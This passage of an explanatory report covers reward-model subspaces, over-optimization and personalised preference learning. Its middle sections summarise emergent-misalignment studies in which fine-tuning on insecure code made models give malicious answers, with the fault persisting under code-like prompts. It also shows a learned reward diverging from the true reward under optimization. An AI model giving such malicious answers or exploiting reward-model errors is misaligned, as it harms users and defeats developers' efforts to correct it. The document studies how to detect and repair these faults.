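| Laplace (normal distribution around the fitted model) | 0.04 | 0.21 |
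| Random sampling of last-layer weights | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Selecting questions didn't significantly improve PreferenceEKF (p = 0.077). By subtraction, PreferenceEKF with random questions did about 0.04 better than the ensemble with selected questions, so most of its advantage must come from how it represents and updates the reward model. Part of the advantage existed before the first selected question, perhaps because the other methods had overfitted the eight warm-up answers.

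The results are weak evidence that restricting the model helps. The only alternative that matched PreferenceEKF represents uncertainty in the last layer alone, which has 64 weights. It took 780 minutes, compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF, and speed matters when a person is waiting for the next question. But the methods differ in many other ways, and the experiments don't include a Kalman filter over all the parameters. Its covariance matrix would have more than 16 million entries instead of 40,000, which is feasible for such a small network, and the comparison would show what the subspace itself contributes.

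Zhou and Biyik varied how they built the subspace on one walking task, with three runs per setting. When the subspace had few directions, those from the training snapshots worked better than random ones. As the number of directions grew, random ones caught up and sometimes did better, so the choice of directions hardly mattered in a large enough subspace.

The 200 snapshots may also contain less information than their number suggests, because they all come from training on eight answers. In a linear reward model, each training step would move the weights along the feature difference of one of the eight pairs, so the snapshots could vary in at most eight directions. A neural network's gradients change during training, which adds directions, but these still depend on what the eight pairs happened to contain.

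When real crowd workers answered the questions, none of the methods predicted their answers well, and selected questions were no better than random ones with any method. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent. Reward models with a few personal directions for each user are one way to address this. More accurate reward models also didn't lead to better policies. Policies trained on the five methods' reward models performed about equally well, and nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

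Zhou and Biyik consider it unclear whether their approach would work for reward models the size of a language model. To separate the savings from selecting questions from the savings from restricting the model, a test would need four groups with the same number of answers, covering each combination of random or selected questions with a restricted or unrestricted model. On Kickstarter, where the DPO-style fit used both kinds of question, selected questions helped at the smallest budgets but hurt at a larger one, so we can't assume that the two choices contribute independently.

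### What optimization does to an error outside the subspace

Zhu and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which the true reward first rose and then fell as training raised the learned reward. This is called *over-optimization*, and leaving a direction out of the subspace can cause it even when people answer without error.

Suppose people like detailed responses but dislike responses far from the usual length, so that the true reward is q − 0.1f², where q is the amount of detail and f is the length, both in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Detail and length have a correlation of 0.8. The subspace contains detail but not length, so the reward model is q. If q and f are normally distributed, the reward model's correlation with the true reward is 0.99 on the starting model's responses, and a test on held-out pairs would reveal almost nothing wrong.

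With λ as the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy under RLHF's objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(q/λ) and rescales. This raises the average detail by 1/λ standard deviations and the average length by 0.8/λ. The true gain is therefore 1/λ − 0.064/λ²:

| Optimization strength 1/λ | Gain in the learned reward | Gain in the true reward |
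|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 16 | −0.4 |

The omission does little harm at first because responses of unusual length are rare. Optimization makes them common, and the harm from the error grows with the square of the distance from the starting model, while the benefit of detail grows only linearly.

Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's responses would not prevent this, because the weight on detail is already about right for those responses. Pessimism doesn't solve the problem either, because its allowance is based on the features in the reward model. The allowance for detail shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows, and there is no allowance for length. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage, but the developers have to know when to stop.

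On-policy comparisons would reveal the error. At 1/λ = 12, the average response is 9.6 standard deviations longer than usual. One more standard deviation of detail adds 1 unit of reward, but the extra length that typically comes with it subtracts about 1.6. So people comparing two of these responses will tend to prefer the less detailed one, the opposite of what the reward model predicts.

If the developers keep the same subspace, they can respond only by lowering the weight on detail, which in this example brings the true gain back to at most 3.9. Adding length to the subspace would let them increase detail while keeping the average length unchanged. With the same divergence from the starting model, that policy would gain 4.8.

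Selecting questions by information gain within the subspace would not reveal the missing direction. If two responses differ only in length, every reward model drawn from the belief gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, so the pair's information gain is zero and the method will not prioritize it. Developers who use such a method therefore need to reserve some questions for pairs drawn at random from the current policy, and check whether the answers depend on anything the subspace leaves out.

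## Whether misalignment in language models lies along a few directions

The example of detail and length was built to have only two directions. A real language model has billions of parameters, and its faults might involve any number of them. The two-stage method can help only if the fault lies along a few directions, because comparisons within a subspace do not correct errors outside it.

Researchers have looked for directions that correspond to misalignment in the changes that training makes to a model's weights and in the model's activations (the numbers that make up its internal representation). Most of their results are not about how many human answers a correction needs.

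### Low-rank changes to the weights

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and training changes each matrix W by some amount ΔW. A singular value decomposition splits this change into a sum of simple terms, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first term is a rank-1 matrix. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, ΔW has about 16.8 million entries, but its first term can be written with about 8,200 numbers.

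In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined models that had learned to reason better through reinforcement learning. They kept only the first term of the change to each weight matrix, scaled it to the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. Across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Models that had learned by imitating worked solutions needed many more terms, and their weights had moved 10 to 100 times as far.

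Measuring accuracy as a share of the trained model's accuracy overstates how much of the gain from training is kept, because a model gets many problems right before training is complete. One of the models reached 83% of its final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark after a tenth of its training. Even for that model, losing 1% of the final accuracy would mean losing less than 6% of the gain from the rest of training, so the main finding still holds.

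However, a rank-1 change differs from a single direction in the two-stage method. Every matrix has its own u₁ and v₁, which Cai and colleagues obtained by decomposing the result of a complete training run. An analyst with these vectors would need to set only one strength per matrix, but would already have the finished model.

Cai and colleagues use the structure before training ends by extrapolating the first term, which grows almost linearly during training, from early checkpoints. With one training algorithm, a model stopped after 40% of its training averaged 46.3% over six benchmarks. Extrapolation raised this to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for full training. With two other algorithms, the extrapolated models reached 95 to 96% of the fully trained score. Stopping early could reduce the number of rewards needed by a factor of up to 2.5, although the extrapolation uses the checkpoints' accuracy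 on problems with known answers.

### Few trained parameters, many answers

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change before training starts. It freezes the weight matrix W, adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, and trains only A and B. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA with training all the weights. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA did as well as full training on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Rank-1 LoRA still has about 3 million adjustable parameters in this model.

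Thinking Machines had expected this result because a program only marks each of the model's solutions right or wrong, which gives at most one bit of information. With about 10,000 problems and 32 solutions to each, the whole run supplies at most 320,000 bits, which 3 million numbers can easily store.

That argument is about storage, not about whether a smaller update can be learned from fewer answers. The experiments suggest that it can't. With the best learning rate for each setting, training progressed almost identically at every LoRA rank and when all the weights were trained. Thinking Machines claim only that LoRA matches the sample efficiency of full training.

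In ordinary regression, fitting fewer unknowns takes fewer labels, but here cutting the unknowns from 8 billion to 3 million did not reduce the number of labels needed. This is probably because unrestricted training already moves the weights mostly along a few directions, as Cai and colleagues found, so the restriction rules out changes that training would not have made anyway.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed a set of random matrices in advance and trained only the multipliers on them, with many parts of the model sharing the same multipliers. Training 13 multipliers by reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training the model to imitate worked solutions instead raised accuracy only to 83% with 13 multipliers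 and 84% with 120.

The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. To train them, the model went through 7,500 problems three times, writing four solutions to each problem on every pass, and a program checked the roughly 90,000 answers. Morris and colleagues were not trying to minimise the number of answers, and fewer might have been enough. But the experiment shows that the size of an update is a poor guide to how much feedback was used to produce it.

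The checking program also takes almost no time to run and rarely errs. If people took ten seconds per answer, about as long as Shah and colleagues' workers took to compare two search results, 90,000 answers would take 250 hours. If they were right only 75% of the time, their edge would be 0.5, and they would have to give roughly four times as many answers for an equally clear signal.

It is also somewhat unclear what training the 13 numbers changed in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Consistent with this, the untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in one of their experiments and 88.2% in another, which uses a baseline from earlier work, so part of the gain may come from how researchers prompt the model or read its answers.

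Training only a few numbers worked less well on harder problems and with other models. Training 13 numbers raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 53.2% for 196 numbers and 55.2% for all 7.6 billion. In a variant of the model specialised in mathematics, training 196 numbers produced only 29% of the gain from full training. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

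### A small study of human preferences

There is much less evidence on models tuned to human preferences. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. He used 80 pairs of responses in which people had marked one as better. For each pair, he copied the tuned model's activations into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

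The middle layers had the largest effect. In one of them, Chaudhury kept only the four largest components of the activations and got an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. He concludes that alignment with human preferences is a low-rank process, "at least for some language models".

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The four components summarise the tuned model's activations as a whole rather than the change made by tuning, so they may largely describe features the tuned model shares with the original. The paper also gives the share of variance they explain as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another, and it names different layers as the important one in different experiments.

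Chaudhury used the 80 pairs to locate a difference between two existing models, one of which had already been tuned. Producing that difference had taken a separate and far larger body of training data, so the result does not show that 80 comparisons are enough to align a model.

### A harmful fault with a few controlling features

Research on *emergent misalignment*, in the AI-safety sense of "misalignment", comes closer to the kind of fault that developers want to correct. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The model then gave malicious answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect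 largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. Their work at OpenAI had three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activations in one layer as a combination of a few active features. It had 2.1 million features to choose from, each with its own direction.
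2. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model misbehaved. For the strongest features, they also subtracted the direction from the fine-tuned models to see whether the misbehaviour stopped.

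Ten features passed this test. The strongest responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in the training text, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. In their main comparison, the increase in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad answers strengthened the malicious ones because imitating them makes bad answers more likely.

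Other work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted single features in four openly available models. They could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to its original behaviour. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

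One feature can have a large effect without accounting for all of a model's misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on different bad datasets showed different mixes of misbehavior, and no single feature reproduced any model's mix. Correcting only the toxic persona feature could therefore leave the false statements in place.

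### Whether different faults share a direction

If every kind of harmful training moved a model along the same direction, developers could find it once and reuse it for later faults. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) makes a case for such a shared direction. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), its method averages the activations behind misaligned and aligned answers separately and takes the difference between the two averages as the direction. For models trained on different harmful datasets, the directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

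Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a wider range of datasets, including coding tasks and the medical data rewritten as code. They used two models with 32 billion parameters and averaged the similarity over all layers:

| Training datasets compared | Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice, insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
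| Risky financial advice, insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice, aesthetic preferences written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when both datasets consist of advice or conversation, but often differ when one dataset is code. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model, the medical model became significantly more misaligned. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned. A list of directions from one fault may therefore fail to correct another fault, or may make it worse.

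Nadaf's results look more favourable to a shared structure. In three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the shifts in activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. But all three were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, so this similarity agrees with the top row of the table.

Nadaf also found common directions in the model before any harmful training, and this time the domains included code. He had the model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations gave four directions for each domain. The average overlap between domains was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would score 0.0008.

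This is compatible with Li and colleagues' argument that prompting a model to play a character differs from fine-tuning it on bad answers. After fine-tuning, harmfulness falls as prompts become less similar to the training data, but they found no such trend with a prompted character.

Misaligned models may also share mechanisms that a comparison of directions misses. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between words, and identifies three locations that several misaligned models share. It reports that activations from one model can partly replace those of another at these locations. Because the replacement is only partial, some of each fault remains specific to its own model.

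### What happens when a subspace is removed

Nadaf removed his subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding his subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. For this model and this kind of training, changing a few directions is enough to prevent or cause the fault, though a direction that controls a fault might also control something useful.

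The removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, and its score for following that training fell from 0.90 to zero. Losing the behaviour did no harm in this case because it was bad advice, and the score partly measures the same thing as the misalignment rate. A related intervention by Nadaf had a clearer drawback. It stopped training from changing certain shared directions in the weights, which reduced misalignment somewhat but also made the model much worse at portraying a competent bad character on request, an ability a novelist might want.

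Timing mattered even more. Removing the subspace from a model that had already become misaligned eliminated only about 36% of the misaligned answers (95% confidence interval 17 to 52%). Nadaf then tried three ways of editing the misalignment out of the finished model's weights, and none worked. After one edit, he extracted the harmful directions again and found about 97% of them still inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

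The two-stage method corrects a model after it has learned the fault, which is when Nadaf's interventions did worst. His edits all used the same method to turn activation directions into weight changes, so another method might do better. He also studied only one model and used another language model to judge its answers.

It can be hard to predict whether a correction will reduce misalignment or increase it. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who pushed a smaller model's activations away from the harmful persona during training. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, apparently because the optimizer compensated for the push. An analyst who adjusts a direction therefore has to test the resulting behaviour rather than rely on the direction's label.

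### How few examples restore a model

Ordinary training can reverse emergent misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure coding answers and trained it further on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, which they count as about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training for the same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

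Targeted comparisons would have to beat this baseline of 120 ordinary examples. Suppose an analyst used comparisons to set the strengths of the ten features, narrowing each to a tenth of its starting range. An evaluator who never erred would need four comparisons per feature, or 40 in total. One who was right 75% of the time would need very roughly 18 per feature, or 180 in total, which is no better than 120 ordinary examples. Even this estimate favours comparisons, because it assumes that the evaluator is just as accurate near the right setting, where the candidates are most similar.

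The ordinary examples also required no human writing, because GPT-4o wrote them. Developers with a well-behaved model can produce as many as they like. Targeted human judgments would be more valuable for faults where no existing model can supply the right answer.

A few benign examples may work so well because the model needs only a small change to recover its original behaviour. GPT-4o already behaved well when the harmful training began, and that training was brief. A model that had a fault throughout its training would have no earlier good behaviour to return to. Wang and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that light fine-tuning can fix other kinds of misalignment.

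### Repairs that fail in other contexts

The misalignment score in these experiments comes from ordinary questions, and a model can do well on these and still give misaligned answers to other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then answer the standard questions well, but they gave misaligned answers again when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the harmful training data.

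Mixing good data with the bad had a similar effect. When 20% of GPT-4o's training data was insecure code and the rest was benign conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the coding template was used. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed ordinary recipes with poisonous recipes for fish. The model responded normally to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its responses to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

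The type of benign data may matter more than its quantity. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice, even though both passed the main test. But *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that repairs transfer broadly between tasks, even without examples that match the original harmful data. These findings are compatible because a repair can transfer to most tasks and still fail on prompts that closely resemble the original training.

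Comparisons on ordinary prompts have the same weakness. If two versions of a model differ only when a prompt looks like code, people who compare their answers to everyday questions will see no difference, so the search along that direction can stop at any point. The analyst has to include prompts where the fault appears, just as comparisons for a reward model have to cover the responses a policy might produce.

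Li and colleagues offer a way to find those contexts when the harmful data are known. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After harmful training, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less reliable. Evaluators could still use the distances to choose which contexts to check first.

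### Finding a direction for an unknown fault

People found all these directions by looking for a problem they already knew about. Anthropic's *persona vectors* (2025) are another example. As Li and colleagues describe the method, the researchers instructed a model to be evil and then to be kind, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They found that narrow fine-tuning could shift a model broadly along such directions. This method requires someone to think of the trait first, whereas the lasso can select a feature that nobody suspected, provided the feature is in the data.

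Wang and colleagues also tried to find the relevant features without using questions that brought out the misbehaviour. They ranked features by how much their activity had changed on the fine-tuning data alone, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. In a separate test, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Changes in activations can therefore reveal a problem before it appears in the model's answers.

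A shortlist like this could save people a lot of reading. Suppose a fault appears in one response in 1,000. People would have to read about 3,000 ordinary responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If strengthening the right feature makes the fault appear in half of the responses, reading five responses per feature would give a 97% chance of seeing it. Checking 100 features would then mean reading 500 responses.

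But this procedure would also raise false alarms. Strengthening the toxic persona feature makes even the original GPT-4o misbehave, so a bad response doesn't show that the model misbehaves in normal use. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether analysts could tell which of the 100 features mattered without knowing the misbehaviour in advance.

They also acknowledge that their case was easy. The fault was conspicuous, another model could grade it, and they could compare the model before and after brief training on a narrow dataset. A developer's usual training is longer and changes many behaviours on purpose, so researchers would have to pick out the features behind an unwanted change from all those behind the intended ones.

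## Directions shared across people, and few questions for each person

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for the features behind a misbehaviour they already knew about. Developers can also find directions without knowing what to look for, by using disagreements between people. If some users keep choosing short answers and others long ones, their comparisons reveal length as a direction. The developer can learn such directions once, from many people, and then ask each new person just enough questions to estimate where they fall along each direction. Both stages here use comparisons, so any reduction in human effort comes from the small number of directions and the choice of questions, not from comparisons being easier than labels.

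### A few weights for each person

The usual model gives person i the reward

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(x, y)

for a response y to a prompt x. The k functions φ are the same for everyone, and the weights w belong to the person. One function might score detail and another humour, although learned functions need not correspond to any word. People choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A table of everyone's rewards, with a row for each person and a column for each response, then has at most k patterns, like the retail chain's table of sales.

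Suppose a pretrained network turns each response into d = 4,096 features, and everyone's reward model combines the same k = 5 linear functions of those features. In the bound for linear reward models, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a person with five unknown weights needs about 1/800 as many comparisons as a person with 4,096. Separate models for 1,000 people would have about 4.1 million weights in total. Models with shared functions would have 20,480 shared weights and 5,000 personal ones, or about 25 per person, and this average approaches five as more people join.

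Even with five weights, a few answers can't place anyone precisely. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of person, or four levels for each weight, and noise reduces this further. The realistic alternative to five personal weights is a single reward model for everyone, since nobody would fit 4,096 weights to ten answers. The single model requires no answers from a new person, so personal weights are useful only if they predict better than it does.

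### What earlier users have to supply

In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give each person an ideal point in a space of responses. The person tends to prefer whichever response lies closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For a linear version of the method, they prove that once about D² people have answered, where D is the number of features, the number of answers needed from each person grows with K, rather than with D as in an earlier result without prototypes.

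For D = 4,096, however, D² is about 17 million people. For a new person, the bound on the extra prediction error is roughly

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

where N is the number of earlier users and m is the number of answers from the new person. With D = 10, K = 2 and N = 10,000, the first term is about 0.12. The second falls from 0.32 to 0.10 as the new person goes from 20 answers to 200, but the first doesn't change. A new person's answers therefore can't make up for having too few earlier users. These are upper bounds, so smaller numbers may be enough in practice.

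When people differ in a simple way, ten answers from each new person can be enough to predict their preferences. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, using preferences that other researchers had constructed from summary length. Most users preferred longer summaries, and the rest preferred shorter ones. After ten answers from each new user, PAL predicted their choices with 91.6% accuracy, compared with about 55% for earlier methods. But these users differ only in whether they prefer longer or shorter summaries, so one noise-free answer would be enough to identify each user's group.

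Real preference data may contain fewer differences between people to learn. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, PAL did slightly better than the previous best reward model even with one prototype, and so no personalisation. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators make such datasets uniform.

### How accurate a few answers are

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, fit the shared functions and the earlier users' weights together. They then freeze the functions and fit only the weights of each new user. The functions are linear in 4,096 features from an existing reward model. The table compares LoRe's accuracy on new users' held-out choices with that of a single linear reward model trained on the same features:

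| Test | Answers from all earlier users | Answers from each new user | One model for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 45,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 45,000 | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, less earlier data | 2,000 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, more earlier data | 3,000 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 2,500 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

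The PersonalLLM users are simulated. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of scores from ten existing reward models, so the preferences vary along at most ten directions. The comparisons are also easy, because each pairs the user's highest-scoring response with the lowest.

The Reddit test uses real choices by 40 workers, 20 of them new. LoRe reached 66.2% with 2,000 answers from the earlier workers and 1,000 from the new ones, while a single model trained on 3,000 answers from earlier workers reached 64.3%. Personal weights therefore added about two percentage points for the same total number of answers, far less than PAL gained with artificial preferences on the same kind of summaries.

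PRISM contains conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. LoRe's ten-point gain on it is large and hard to explain. Four answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of person, and the earlier users gave fewer answers than a single shared function has weights. PAL matched LoRe on the earlier users but reached only 59.0% accuracy on new ones. LoRe's accuracy rose as new users gave more answers, so the personal weights contributed something, but part of the gain may come from how LoRe trains the shared functions. Giving each new user the average weights would help separate the two effects. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) calls the evidence for personalised methods mixed, citing work by Rezk and colleagues in which a single model often did as well or better.

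### Questions built for one person

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 2025) also choose which questions to ask each new person. Their method, PReF, first arranges earlier users' answers in a table and uses a singular value decomposition to get rough estimates of the functions and weights. It then adjusts both to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Doubling a function and halving everyone's weight on it would not change any prediction, so they penalize large weights to keep the fit stable.

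For a new person, PReF looks for the direction in which the weights are least certain. If the person's first few questions were all about length, for example, the next might be about humour. PReF then has a language model write two responses whose scores differ along that direction. The Kickstarter analyst had to search existing records for useful cases, but a language model can write them on request. The quality of the questions depends on how well the model writes these responses. If the funnier response is also longer, the person's answer may reflect a preference about length.

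Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF can determine a person's weights with 10 to 20 questions, and needs up to 30 times fewer answers from that person than standard RLHF to perform equally well. In tests where language models played the users, PReF needed only five answers to beat a standard reward model. In a test with real people, the personalised responses beat GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how much the personal answers contributed, since tuning can also make responses more appealing to almost everyone. A more direct test would compare responses tuned to each person with responses tuned to someone else.

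### Predicting preferences from a person's background

A developer may be able to predict a new person's preferences without asking them anything. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use characteristics such as age and education. Their reward is xᵀΘφ, where x lists the person's characteristics, φ contains the features of a prompt and response, and Θ is a matrix of unknown weights. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 features, Θ has 81,920 entries, but if it has rank 3, about 12,300 numbers are enough to describe it.

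Lee and colleagues' method, LoCo-RLHF, uses the first part of the data to estimate a subspace containing the combinations of characteristics and features that matter, and the rest to refit the model. The refit drops only the terms in which both the characteristics and the features lie outside the estimated subspace. For a pattern of strength 10 with both directions off by 5 degrees, the dropped part has size 10 × sin² 5°, or about 0.08. Adjusting only the strengths of the estimated patterns, as in the retail chain's table, would leave an error of at least 0.87 even if only one direction were off by 5 degrees.

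To reach this accuracy, the second stage has to refit almost all of the 12,300 numbers, whereas adjusting only the strengths would mean fitting three. The approach makes the model much smaller than an unrestricted one, but the second stage still needs more than a handful of questions.

LoCo-RLHF then chooses a policy pessimistically, as Zhu and colleagues do, but measures uncertainty only in the reduced space. One of the simulations used 20 characteristics, 29 features and rank 3. For those values, the bound on the policy's shortfall implies that the method needs about a quarter as many answers as it would without the rank restriction. The policy did better than both alternatives tested, one pessimistic and one not, though its advantage shrank as the rank rose from 1 to 5.

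It also did better on PersonalLLM, but Lee and colleagues drew the users' characteristics at random and built the low-rank matrix themselves, so the results can't show whether age or education predicts what real people want. Two people with the same recorded characteristics would also receive the same responses, even if their tastes differ.

### Dimensions with names

Learned functions are usually hard to interpret, so people can't check what a model has concluded about them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, build the shared dimensions from written reasons instead:

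1. A language model sees pairs of options, such as two films, and writes reasons for choosing each.
2. Language models condense the reasons into 10 to 15 named dimensions. One for moral dilemmas is privacy, which runs from "public" to "private".
3. A language model judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgments into scores.
4. A regression finds the direction in a 4,096-number embedding of the options that best predicts each dimension's scores.

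When the directions are shared across people, each person's choices have to determine only about ten weights. After each choice, the system can also list what it infers about the person, for example that they love emotional depth in films, and the person can correct any mistakes. A penalty in the fit pulls the weights towards the corrected values.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. With choices alone, the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

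Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the options vary most, needs no written reasons. The named dimensions predicted better than principal component analysis for dilemmas and about equally well for films. For films, then, the named dimensions made the model readable but no more accurate.

When people could correct an inference only by confirming or removing it, accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas and fell by 0.7 points for films, though the fall is not a reliable difference. When they could move the inference along a five-level scale, accuracy rose by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices.

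It is unclear whether corrections save people effort. The system showed three inferences after each choice, so each participant made 20 choices and reviewed 60 inferences. The experiment didn't compare this with asking for more choices, which might have raised accuracy as much. Participants preferred the corrected profiles for films even in the group where corrections didn't improve accuracy, so people's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

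The names also depend on which reasons the language model generates, so a reason that matters to some people may have no dimension if the model never generates it. The dimensions captured about 15% of the variation between films or dilemmas, but only 6% of the variation between chatbot responses. Much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, but these percentages don't measure how much.

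### When the earlier users are too alike

Shared functions can represent only the differences that appear in earlier users' comparisons. Suppose everyone who likes detail also likes humour to the same degree. A model can then learn one direction from their comparisons, detail plus humour, but it cannot learn to score the two separately. That direction cannot represent the preferences of a new person who wants detail without jokes.

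Kang's second paper makes this precise with a *user-diversity condition*, which requires the users' weights to cover every direction that could change which response is best for someone. The condition holds if the average of wwᵀ over users, a k × k matrix, has full rank. Two users with weights (1, 1) and (2, 1) pass this rank test, but users with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) fail because both lie on the same line. When the condition holds, the total shortfall of a system that keeps learning from its users stays bounded however long it runs. Kang argues that otherwise the total must grow at least logarithmically.

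The second claim is weaker than it sounds. Kang measures the shortfall on the same users who supply the comparisons, and assumes that each user's best response beats the others by a fixed margin. If two reward models differ only in directions that none of these users cares about, both models give the same scores for each user, and therefore the same best response. Under these assumptions, it is hard to see how the condition could fail. Kang's guarantee for comparisons from a single batch also doesn't require the condition.

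Diversity matters more for newcomers, who may care about a direction that no earlier user did. Passing the full-rank test also doesn't guarantee quick learning. If users' weights barely vary in some direction, finding that direction takes a great many comparisons. Kang's online simulation, which passes a diversity test, ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, or about 40,000 answers each, although most of the mistakes came early.

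### People outside the shared dimensions

Even a well-estimated set of dimensions can fail to represent a person's preferences. PAL and LoRe allow only weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. If every shared function in LoRe rewards humour, no mixture of them can penalise it. PReF allows negative weights, so it can represent someone who dislikes humour, but none of the three methods can represent a preference about something that has no effect on any of the shared functions.

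How much accuracy is lost for this person depends on how far their preferences are from what the shared functions can represent. Suppose the differences between responses are spread evenly in all directions, and the person's true feature weights are 40 degrees from the closest reward that the shared functions can represent. The two rewards then agree on about 1 − 40/180, or 78%, of pairs. At 60 degrees they agree on about 67%, and at 90 degrees on about half. More answers from this person can't raise these figures, just as more comparisons can't restore a feature that the lasso has missed.

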